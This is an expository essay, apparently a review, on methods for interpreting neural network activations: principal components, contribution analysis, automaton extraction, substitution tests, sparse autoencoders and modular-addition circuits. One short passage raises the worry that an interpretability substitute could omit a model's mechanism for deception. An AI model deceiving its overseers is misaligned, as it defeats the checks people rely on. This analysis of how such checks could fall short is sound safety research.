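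However, this remedy works only when the network has an output unit for each category of interest and a hidden layer that feeds it directly. Because *z*ⱼ is so close to the output, it measures how firmly the network chose a sound but gives little information about the steps that led to that choice.

### Analysing contributions instead of activations

An analyst can also multiply each activation by its output weight and apply PCA to the products. According to Shultz and Elman's *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, Sanger introduced this method, called contribution analysis, in 1989 and applied it to a small version of NETtalk. Sanger reasoned that a unit has little effect on an output if either its activation or its weight to that output is small, even if the other is large. Each product was also multiplied by the sign of the correct answer, so that a positive contribution pushed the output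 in the right direction.

If we ignore that sign, unit 1 in the example contributes 0 to the output and unit 2 contributes 1 or −1, so Y now accounts for all the variance. Rescaling the network doesn't change this, because 10 × 0.1 equals 1 × 1.

Shultz and Elman adapted the method to networks that add hidden units one at a time during training. In these networks, every input unit and every hidden unit has its own connection to the output, so the hidden activations only partly determine the output.

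Shultz, Oshima-Takane and Takane then improved it in two ways in *Analysis of Unstandardized Contributions in Cross Connected Networks*. They dropped the sign of the correct answer, which the network doesn't have when it processes an input. They also stopped standardising the contributions, because standardising removes the information that the weights had added. If unit 1 had an output weight of 0.001, its contributions would be 0.003 and −0.003, and standardising would make them as large as those of unit 2.

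The difference was clearest on a hard task in which the network had to decide which of two interlocking spirals each of 194 points was on. PCA of the standardised contributions never separated the spirals. With unstandardised contributions, two components together put all but 11 points of each spiral on the correct side.

However, those two components accounted for only 20.7% and 9.8% of the variance. The largest component, with 40.7%, followed one of the input coordinates. So even when the analysis includes the weights, the largest component need not be the one that matters most to the answer.

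A component can account for most of the variance in the contributions and still have little effect on the output, because contributions can cancel. Suppose one unit contributes 5 when X is present and −5 when it is absent, while another contributes the opposite amount, plus 1 when Y is present or −1 when it is absent. The output unit adds the two contributions, so its answer depends only on Y. But the covariance matrix of the contributions has 25 and 26 on the diagonal and −25 elsewhere. Its first component accounts for 99% of the variance and follows X almost entirely.

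Contribution analysis has a further problem in deep networks. It counts only a unit's direct connection to the output, but a unit in an early layer acts mainly through the layers in between. No single weight describes that influence, because it depends on how active the intermediate units are and so changes from one input to the next.

### Two features that the network computes equally well

In the networks discussed so far, we don't know how much variance each feature should have. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, designed a task that allows a fair comparison between features. They trained a four-layer network to answer two independent questions about a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1, and the hard question was whether an odd number of four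 other inputs were 1. Knowing just one of those four inputs doesn't help, because changing any of the others reverses the answer.

The trained network answered both questions perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then examined the layer just before the output. From that layer on, the network processes the two features in the same way, computing one weighted sum for each answer.

For each feature, they found the best linear prediction *ĥ*ₐ of the activation vector for input *a* from the feature's value. With *m* for the mean vector, the variance explained is in essence

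*R*² = 1 − Σₐ‖*h*ₐ − *ĥ*ₐ‖² / Σₐ‖*h*ₐ − *m*‖²

except that they fitted the prediction on one set of inputs and measured *R*² on another. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, a later paper addressed to neuroscientists, put the result at over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two components shows two clean clusters, which match the easy feature exactly. An analyst would have no reason to suspect that the network was also solving a much harder problem. The hard feature shows up on the next component, and it moves further down the list as the network learns more easy features.

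A tenfold difference in variance means that the two answers to the hard question lie about √10, or 3.2, times closer together than the two answers to the easy one. To separate both pairs equally well, the output weights must be about 3.2 times as large along the hard feature's direction. This fits the paper's finding that a much smaller shift in the activation vector was enough to reverse the hard answer.

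### Why the easy feature takes up more room

Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two main causes. Networks learn easy features sooner, and features learned sooner tend to take up more variance. Even before training, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from the network with at least 98% accuracy. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close.

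The other cause is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To compute whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, it can check that at least one is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for the first without the second and for the second without the first. The intermediate steps take up variance that doesn't count towards the feature itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured how much variance all the possible patterns of the relevant inputs explained together. When they used this broader measure and trained the hard question first, the gap disappeared.

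So the 5% figure understates how much of the layer relates to the hard question. But an analyst could correct this only if they already knew which four inputs were involved.

The variance a feature explains also depends on how common the feature is. Features present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because the network gets more practice on common features. Part of the difference is probably arithmetic, since a feature present in a proportion *p* of the inputs has a variance proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. The rare features would therefore explain less variance even if the network separated their two values just as widely.

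The bias doesn't always favour easy features, so analysts can't correct for it simply by discounting them. In one type of image network, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour, although colour was easier and the network learned it first. Some training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. In transformers, features that came earlier in the model's output generally took up more variance than later ones.

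The imbalance also affects comparisons between networks, such as Laakso and Cottrell's, which ranked distances. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks sometimes looked less similar to each other than to networks trained on easier tasks. A low similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute different things, and a high score may mean only that they share their easiest features.

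### What variance is still good for

Lampinen and colleagues do not advise giving up on such analyses. The easy feature that dominates the plot does affect the output, so finding it is informative. Variance also influences what a later stage of training is likely to pick up, which makes it useful to an analyst who wants to predict this. When Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on this kind of layer, using a label that both features predicted equally well, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature as long as both were good predictors.

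The analyst gets an incomplete picture of the network. In their 2025 paper, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect and neglect others that matter just as much. They give the extreme case of computing with encrypted data, where a system uses information that no simple analysis of its internal states would find.

Treating all directions alike, regardless of variance, would not help much. The network with two outputs can use at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer, however many units that layer has, so most directions are irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible and then looking for the internal states behind each part of it. An analyst who knew that the network could answer the hard question would at least notice that the two clusters don't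 explain how. Their advice is good for a network with two outputs, but much harder to follow for a language model that can answer questions about almost anything.

### A few enormous activations in language models

Language models also have a far more extreme imbalance, which has little to do with easy and hard features. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes single activations that exceed 100 and are around 1,000 times as large as the median. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a table of about 40,000 activations contained at most four of these massive activations.

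A single large entry can dominate a distance. Suppose an activation vector has 4,000 entries, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1. Its squared distance from the origin is about 1,004,000, and the large entry contributes 1,000,000 of that, or 99.6%.

Centring removes this entry only if it is the same for every token, which it usually isn't. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, has massive activations on the first token of diverse inputs. If the entry is 1,000 for one token in a hundred and near 0 for the others, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000,000, or 9,900. If each of the other 3,999 entries has a variance of 1, the large entry accounts for 71% of the total variance. The first component would then separate the first token of each text from all the others, and leaving out that token would change the whole analysis.

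Massive activations can have a very local cause. In Qwen3-4B, they appear in one layer, whose unusually large weights amplify a few dimensions, and later layers pass them on. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single entry in the vector entering such a layer controls whether massive activations appear. The position of this entry is fixed in any given model. An analyst could therefore mistake the resulting component for a broad concept when it reflects the effect of one number crossing a threshold.

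Massive activations may well do something for the model, but *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports evidence that their effect on the output is not in proportion to their effect on distances. In several earlier transformers, a few "rogue dimensions", sometimes fewer than 1% of the total, dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity but did not dominate the models' behaviour to the same degree. These dimensions were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. Correcting for them made the similarities between word vectors agree better with human judgements. So reducing the influence of large values helped here, whereas standardising had spoiled the analysis of the two spirals. We can't tell which treatment is right without looking at the readout.

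### An average readout for a deep network

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a way to estimate a readout for the middle layers of a language model. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic. They calculated how a very small change in the activation vector *h* at layer ℓ would change the vector in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. This gives a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which differs from one context to the next. They averaged it over 1,000 texts:

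*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying *J*_ℓ by the model's unembedding vectors gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. Moving the activation vector along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" at that point or later. In the two-unit network, the same calculation would give the output weights, (0, 1). The method is therefore roughly equivalent to Bullinaria's projection, but for a network with many layers between the activations and the output.

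Only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of activation space that such small combinations can reach. They report that it never explains more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would.

That share is small, but considerable for so few directions. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, 25 directions chosen at random would carry about 0.5%.

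To test how much the J-space part matters, the researchers made a vector for each of many concepts by recording the activation vector after the request "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space part of each vector typically accounted for 6–7% of its variance. They then asked the model to think of, for example, a sport and name it, and swapped the vector for the sport it chose with the vector for another sport. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, which accounted for over 90% of the variance. They scaled both changes to the same size, so the difference in results is not due to one change being larger.

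Gurnee and colleagues chose the directions in this comparison for their effect on the words the model produces, which partly guaranteed that moving along them would change those words.

Their test of intermediate steps missing from the output is more convincing. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 90 prompts, using vectors for the intermediate step that they had obtained without the J-space method. The J-space part held roughly 10–15% of the variance in these vectors. Swapping it produced the answer that fitted the new step in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space part from changing in response.

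This is good evidence that some tasks depend mostly on a small share of the variance, but it doesn't show that the remaining 90% is unused. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, across a range of layers. When they used the widest range of layers, the model almost completely lost the ability to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider, but it did about as well as before on sentiment classification and a standard multiple-choice exam. Anthropic's summary that Claude lost its "higher-order cognitive functions" seems too broad for these results.

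The method covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and because it averages over many contexts, it can miss a direction that matters in only a few. In roughly the first third of the layers, the directions yield nothing readable, and Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that the method fails there.

One of their experiments suggests that even a good readout can't fully settle what the network uses, because that depends on the task. They gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced the J-space direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was detectable in the J-space in both cases, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

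## Does a network reduced to its clusters or leading components behave like the original?

A substitution test is one way to check whether a summary of a network's activations leaves out something important. The analyst replaces each activation vector at the layer of interest with a simplified one, runs the rest of the network, and compares the output with the original.

If the summary consists of clusters, the replacement is the centre of the cluster that the vector belongs to. If it consists of the first *k* principal components, the replacement is

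*ĥ* = *m* + Σⱼ [*v*ⱼ · (*h* − *m*)] *v*ⱼ

where *m* is the mean activation vector and the sum runs over those *k* components.

In the two-unit example, keeping one component or using two clusters changes A and B to (3, 0) and C and D to (−3, 0). This has no effect on the output if it depends only on unit 1, but if it depends only on unit 2, the output unit receives 0 for every input. The first component carries 90% of the variance in both cases, but the test results differ because the test includes the readout.

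Keeping all the components preserves any network's behavior, so the question is how few are enough. Recurrent networks are harder to reduce this way, because each simplified state feeds into the next and small errors can build up. Researchers nevertheless tried a more radical substitution on these networks first.

### Turning clusters into a machine

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, which correspond to the nodes of a finite-state grammar. Each symbol it reads moves it along an arrow to the next state, and some states count as "accept". If the hidden states of a recurrent network form clusters, the clusters might play the part of the machine's states. The analyst can then extract a machine in three steps:

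1. Run many strings through the trained network, record the hidden state after each symbol, and cluster these states.
2. For each cluster and each symbol, record which cluster the network moves to next. Also record whether the network accepts or rejects a string that ends there.
3. Merge any clusters that no further string could tell apart.

Suppose that a network has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s, and that its hidden states form three clusters:

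| Cluster | Answer | Next cluster after a 0 | Next cluster after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | accept | P | Q |
| Q | reject | Q | R |
| R | accept | R | Q |

P and R lie in different places, but they give the same answer now and after any further string. Merging them leaves a machine with two states, one for an even number of 1s and one for an odd number. This machine contains none of the original network's weights or activation vectors.

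In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on strings that did or did not belong to a small grammar. They could extract the grammar during and after training, without knowing it beforehand. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* describes similar networks that were trained only on short strings but often classified every test string correctly, up to a length of 1,000. The paper concludes that the networks emulate finite-state machines.

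Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, examined the quality of the extracted rules more closely. They divided the range of each hidden unit into equal intervals and treated each combination of intervals as a region. Starting from the network's initial state, their program tried every possible input symbol in each region it reached, until it found no new regions. Different divisions can produce different finite-state machines, and Omlin and Giles acknowledge that their algorithm can extract more than one from the same network.

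### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that machines extracted in this way can be illusions. By the standard definition, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. But clustering groups states by their current positions, and states that are close now may not stay close.

In one of Kolen's examples, a system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. An observer who records only which third of the range the number is in will see the system sometimes stay in the lowest third (0.1 becomes 0.2) and sometimes move from there to the middle third (0.2 becomes 0.4). The transitions in a state machine built from these records look random, even though the system follows an exact rule. Smaller regions only delay the problem, since two numbers that start 0.001 apart are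 about half the range apart nine steps later. Kolen showed that nearby points also spread apart in a network with three recurrent units. After 50 steps, a thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 had spread over the whole region that the network visits.

He also argued that the observer's choice of regions can change what kind of machine seems to be at work. For example, an observer might watch a dot on a spinning wheel and note at regular intervals whether it is on the right or the left. The record is a run of r's, then a run of l's, and so on, and the two runs in each turn differ in length by at most one. In records from wheels of many speeds, the runs can have any length. A finite-state machine can't check that two runs of any length match, but a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule system, can. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of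 two, the same wheels produce three runs to match, which requires a still more powerful system.

The argument about wheels seems to me the weaker of the two. Kolen gets these grammars only by pooling wheels of different speeds, but an analyst has one trained network, and a single wheel produces at most three kinds of turn. The argument about divergence is more serious, but Kolen chose the weights of his three-unit network to make it diverge. Small differences can hardly grow like that in a network that classifies strings of 1,000 symbols correctly, at least not where they affect the answer. Kolen did establish, however, that an analyst can't assume that a cluster is a state of the computation.

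He made an exception for engineers who only want a machine and will throw the network away. Others changed the network instead. Das and Mozer, for example, built clustering into the training, assuming that each hidden state is a noisy copy of one of a finite set of true states. That may produce better machines, but it doesn't help us understand a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Letting the network correct the division

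Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* instead of fixing the regions in advance. L* learns a machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher supplies a string on which the machine fails.

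A trained network can answer the first kind of question directly. The second is harder, because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore kept a second description of the network, which divided its hidden states into regions, starting with just one. Their program followed strings through both descriptions until the two gave conflicting results, then ran the strings involved through the network itself. If the proposed machine was wrong, the program gave L* the string as a counterexample, and L* proposed a better machine. If the division was wrong, two hidden states that later led to different answers were sharing a region, so the program split it.

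The first split deliberately created many regions, and each later split added only one. Every split was a response to actual strings that the network treated differently. This is a good answer to Kolen because the splits separate states by what happens next, as his definition requires.

The method recovered seven standard test grammars in under two seconds each. For random languages that need ten states, the extracted machines agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of strings of up to 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, dividing each unit's range into two intervals did not produce a complete machine within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had over 60,000 states. Even the smallest of these networks had 50 units per layer, so two intervals per unit make about a quadrillion possible regions.

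The difference from clustering was clearest for strings with balanced parentheses. No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting, so each machine is correct only down to some depth. Weiss and colleagues' machines were correct to a depth of 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. The machines they built using k-means, with up to 100 clusters, handled nesting only approximately, to a depth of 3, and accepted some unbalanced strings.

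The search for counterexamples also uncovered mistakes that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, had 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but it also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which don't contain an @. On those 42,000 strings alone, an extracted machine that recognised email addresses correctly would have seemed a perfect description of the network.

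The machine and the regions can agree with each other without either being equivalent to the network. And a small, accurate machine exists only if the network's behaviour is simple enough. For the email network, L* proposed a machine with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

Weiss and colleagues return the machine that L* builds from the network's answers. They use the regions of hidden space only to find that machine's mistakes, and a machine built from the regions alone is often less accurate. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, also abstracts a machine from what a network does, without regard to its layout or weights. Such machines are good evidence of what a network does, but weaker evidence that it works through the clusters in its hidden layer.

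### A sentiment network that moves along a line

Some tasks require a network to track a quantity rather than separate states. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. In their main example, which used Yelp reviews, the first two or three components accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states. In untrained networks, the same reviews produced hidden states spread over many more dimensions.

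A plot of the first two components showed the hidden state starting near the middle. Words like "amazing" pushed it towards one end, words like "horrible" towards the other, and neutral words hardly moved it. To find out why it stayed where the words had put it, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are hidden states that barely change when the network receives no input. They found about 500, arranged roughly along a line in the direction of the readout weights.

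Near a fixed point, a linear equation approximates the network's next step:

Δ*h*ₜ = *J*_rec Δ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *J*_inp *x*ₜ

Here Δ*h* is the distance from the fixed point, *x* is the current word's vector, and the two matrices contain the derivatives of the next state. Each eigenvalue λ of *J*_rec determines how long a push in one direction lasts. The push is multiplied by λ at each word, so it decays with a time constant of about |1/ln|λ|| words, which is 1,000 words for an eigenvalue of 0.999 and 100 for 0.99. The average review has about 175 words, so a push at the first word has 84% of its strength left at the end if the eigenvalue is 0.999, but 17% if it is 0.99.

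In the Yelp network, the direction along the line had the longest memory, about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. So the network seems to keep a running count of positive and negative words, and the readout takes the total. The same arrangement appeared in nearly all the networks, across four architectures and three sets of reviews. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), later work extended this finding to tasks with *N* categories, where the line becomes a figure with *N* corners, such as a triangle for three.

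This is a better explanation than a plot alone, since it includes the readout and accounts for how the state moves. But it did not fully pass a substitution test. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues used the linear equation to predict a single step from the network's true state, the error was around 10%. When they ran the equation through whole reviews, the errors accumulated, and it classified the reviews much less accurately than the network did. A linear model trained directly on the reviews did only about 3% worse than the original network, so the equation did not fall short because the task needs a nonlinear network. The equation also used every dimension of the hidden state, so this did not test the line by itself.

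A running count ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network might handle "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the networks have some further mechanism for handling word order, because several did better than a model that uses only which words occur. The Yelp network scored 95.05% and the word model 93.37%. On IMDb film reviews, though, the word model beat all four networks. Classifying most reviews evidently doesn't require word order, so a description that leaves it out could agree with a network on the great majority of them.

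*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used an artificial task to look for what a reduction to the line leaves out. In this task, "extremely" strengthened the sentiment of the next word, and "not" reversed the sentiment of the words in the next four steps. The trained network again had its line, but it also had directions with short memories associated with these two words. Reducing the network to the line would discard those directions.

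### Transformers that no longer match on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran the substitution test on transformers and varied the inputs systematically. They simplified the attention heads. Each head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, then compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head takes from that key's token.

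The main task was to predict the closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A small two-layer transformer learned this from 200,000 strings. It was perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with other types of bracket, and nearly perfect on new patterns. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, it was about 75% accurate.

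Plots of the leading components suggested that the first layer computes how deeply each bracket is nested, and the second finds the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. Researchers had already written a transformer by hand that solves the task this way.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys of the second layer, using 1,000 training strings to find the components and clusters. One version used singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and kept only the leading dimensions. Another replaced each query and key with the nearest k-means centre. On familiar patterns, four of the 32 dimensions were enough to match nearly 100% of the original network's predictions. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The clustered version showed the same kind of gap between familiar and new patterns.

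New patterns were the norm here. Long patterns hardly ever repeat by chance, so the strings with familiar patterns were all short, with at most 30 brackets. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings in the same way as the training data, almost all of them had new patterns, and the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The simplified network was therefore failing even on the kind of strings the original had learned from.

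They also tried a simplification that didn't depend on any data and took all its information from the token with the best-matching key. This version matched the original except on more deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. That is also a failure, because an analyst who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

### Does this happen outside bracket puzzles?

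Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with a larger transformer, which they trained on Java functions to predict the next character. They then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models consistently agreed with the original more on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

The gap depended on what the network had to predict. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which can often be predicted from the nearby text. It was largest for names that had occurred earlier in the function. One head seemed to copy these names. With only 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, the network made the same prediction as the original for 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in the other languages.

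The gap did not appear in every test. Simplification did no more harm in deeply nested Java than in ordinary Java. When a network translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands, there was a small gap for longer sequences but none for a familiar verb in new combinations. All of these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part at a time. Simplifying everything at once could make the gaps larger.

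### Why the simplified network fails

One of the leading components encoded whether the bracket depth was odd or even. The simplified network preserved this information but represented the exact depth less precisely. When it chose the wrong bracket, its choice tended to be off by two in depth. An opening bracket and its partner always have an even number of brackets between them, so in short strings, whether the depth is odd or even may be enough to identify the right one. Longer and deeper strings contain more wrong brackets that also meet this condition.

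The choice of data can cause such losses by itself. Suppose that unit 1 of a small network outputs 3 when X is present and −3 when it is absent, and unit 2 outputs 1 when a feature Z is present and 0 when it is absent. The network outputs "yes" if unit 1 plus five times unit 2 is positive. X is present in half of the analyst's inputs and Z in only 1%, independently of X. The first component then reflects X and accounts for 99.9% of the variance. A simplified network that keeps only this component gives a different answer only when Z is present and X is absent, so it matches the original on 99.5% of the inputs. On new inputs that all contain Z, with X still present in half, it matches the original on only half.

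Friedman and colleagues think that recomputing the components from data that include the new inputs would help in some cases. This isn't always enough. If Z is present in half of the inputs, unit 2 still accounts for only 2.7% of the variance. The first component still leaves it out, and the two networks disagree on a quarter of the inputs. As we saw with the easy and hard questions, a feature can matter to the output even if it accounts for little of the variance.

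### Newer substitutes for the original network

Since then, many researchers have replaced PCA and k-means with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few "features", which it selects from a very large learned set. Barez and colleagues describe a "proxy fidelity problem" with such substitutes, which may contain features that the original network lacks. They ask whether anyone could call a model safe because its substitute contained no mechanism for deception. No one could if the substitute might also omit mechanisms that the original has.

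Dictionary-based methods still depend on the data. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that they align with the directions in which familiar inputs vary and become less faithful when the inputs change. The experiments covered an artificial network and two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, with text from other periods or subject areas and text designed to mislead.

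Two other papers seem to disagree about which layers are safest to replace, but both can be right because they measured different things on different inputs. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) compared a model's output probabilities before and after the substitution, and found that they generally stayed closer when the substitution was in a later layer. A change in a late layer has fewer layers left in which to grow before it reaches the output. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) searched for the inputs to GPT-2 that made the error in the activation vector itself largest, and found that the substitutes for later layers were less faithful. An analyst who reports that a substitute is "faithful" therefore has to specify how they measured this and on which inputs.

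### What passing the test shows

If a simplified network gives the same outputs as the original, and the rest of the network was left unchanged, then whatever the analyst removed was not needed for those inputs. The percentage of variance explained cannot show this. High agreement still needs a baseline, because if 90% of the correct answers are "no", a network whose hidden layer always contains the same vector can agree with the original 90% of the time. The analyst should at least test two baselines, one that replaces the hidden layer's output with its mean vector and one that keeps the same number of randomly chosen directions.

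The parts of the network that aren't simplified also do much of the computation. In the bracket experiment, the queries and keys of the second layer were simplified, but the full first layer still computed the depths. If the simplified network had matched the original, that would have shown that a few dimensions carry enough information to find the right bracket, but not how the network computed that information.

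A simplified network might also give the original's answers while relying on different words. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which is about using one language model to explain another, recommends removing parts of the input one at a time and checking whether both models react the same way. This test would be a useful addition here.

A reduced network can also fail to behave like the original even when the clusters are real, because the centre of a cluster may lie where no real activation vector does. In a language model, for example, the activation vectors for the twelve months lie around a circle. Their mean lies inside it, and the later layers may process that mean abnormally.

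The test must include the kinds of input that the analyst wants to make claims about. Friedman and colleagues give an example from research on the retina, which scientists had long studied with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and no experiment with bars could have revealed that. Similarly, a high score on familiar inputs, however many there are, is not enough to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations. The analyst should also score each type of input separately, because an average over all the characters in a program would have hidden the copying head's failures. And it's worth searching deliberately for disagreements, as Weiss and colleagues did, because tests on 42,000 ordinary strings had not revealed that the email network would accept "25.net".

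## Do the methods recover a computation that is already known?

A substitution test compares a simplified network with the original, but nobody knows how the original works. A more direct test is to apply the methods to a system whose computation is already known and check whether they recover it.

### Six components of a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran this test on a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. Engineers understand the chip completely. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that switch parts of the chip on or off, moves numbers between small stores called registers, and does arithmetic in a dedicated circuit.

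The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording recorded these states while the chip started up each of three video games, producing a table for each game with one row per moment and one column per transistor. They reduced the Space Invaders table with non-negative matrix factorisation, a relative of PCA. This method approximates the table with a few patterns of transistor activity, each with a strength that changes over time. All the numbers have to be zero or positive, so the patterns can only add to one another, and they don't have to be perpendicular.

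They kept six components and compared them with 25 chip signals whose purpose they knew. One component closely followed the clock, which sets the pace of the chip's operations. Another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

These labels are correct, and the chip needs all three signals to work. But Jonas and Kording concluded that they had learned little about how the chip processes information. The clock ticks the same way whatever the program is doing, so we can't use a component that tracks it to explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers.

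The analysts also had a lot of freedom. They chose six components by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results. Comparing six components with 25 signals gives 150 possible matches. The match with the clock is too strong to be a coincidence, but weaker matches could be due to chance.

Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for the poor result. The chip was only starting up games, so much of what it can do never appeared in the data. Their method was linear, although transistors interact nonlinearly. The chip is also hierarchical, with transistors making up logic gates and gates making up adders, but the analysis returns a flat list of components.

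Disabling the chip's transistors one at a time didn't help much either. It identified 186 transistors that were each necessary for just one of the three games. But these transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and nobody designed them for a particular game, so it would be misleading to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

A chip may be a poor stand-in for a brain, since people designed it and its parts work quite differently. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, nothing about it is random, and the recording is complete. That reply is reasonable for brains, but for artificial networks a better test is to apply the methods to a network trained on a very simple task.

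### Why a network would put numbers on a circle

The most popular task of this kind is modular addition, where counting starts again after a fixed number. On a clock face it starts again after 12, so 7 + 9 is 4. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used 59 numbers instead of 12, which gives 3,481 pairs to add.

The network first looks up an embedding, a list of values learned during training, for each of the two input numbers. It then processes the two embeddings, scores each of the 59 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score.

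Zhong and colleagues applied PCA to the embeddings of trained networks and often found the numbers arranged in a circle in the plane of the first two components. The embedding of the number *a* was roughly

(cos(2π*ka*/*p*), sin(2π*ka*/*p*))

where *p* is the size of the ring and *k* is a whole number that says how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. Further pairs of components gave more circles, with different values of *k*.

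Each number starts with an arbitrary embedding, so the network can learn that 8 comes after 7 only from the table of sums. Adding 1 to *a* and subtracting 1 from *b* leaves the answer unchanged everywhere on the ring, so it is natural for the similarity of two numbers to depend only on how far apart they are. PCA turns such similarities into a cosine and a sine, as it does for the months of the year.

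Neighbours on the circle need not be consecutive numbers. Multiplying every number by 17 keeps all the sums correct, so the network can just as well use a circle with *k* = 17. On this circle, 7 is next to 0, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 on a ring of 59.

Networks often arrange the numbers in a circle, but not always. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls these circles a "robust empirical regularity" and cites seven studies, including one by Zhong and colleagues. But by that study's strict measure, only 34% of its successful one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and only 6–12% of those with two to four layers did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or looped curves and still got every sum right.

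### One sum, two methods

Modular addition differs from the microprocessor in that we know exactly what function the network computes, but not how it computes it. Researchers have to work out possible methods and then check which one fits.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier described a method that Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Zhong and colleagues proposed a second one, the pizza. Here is how each adds 7 and 9 on a ring of 12, where each step is 30 degrees:

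| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers on the circle | 210° and 270° | 210° and 270° |
| Combine them | Add the angles to get 480°, the same as 120° | Find the midpoint, which lies at 240°, 0.87 from the centre |
| Find the answer | 120° is the position of 4 | Double the angle to get 480°, the same as 120°, which is the position of 4 |

The network has coordinates to work with, not angles. The coordinates of 7 are (−0.87, −0.5) and those of 9 are (0, −1). The clock uses the rules for the cosine and sine of a sum:

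cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* = 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

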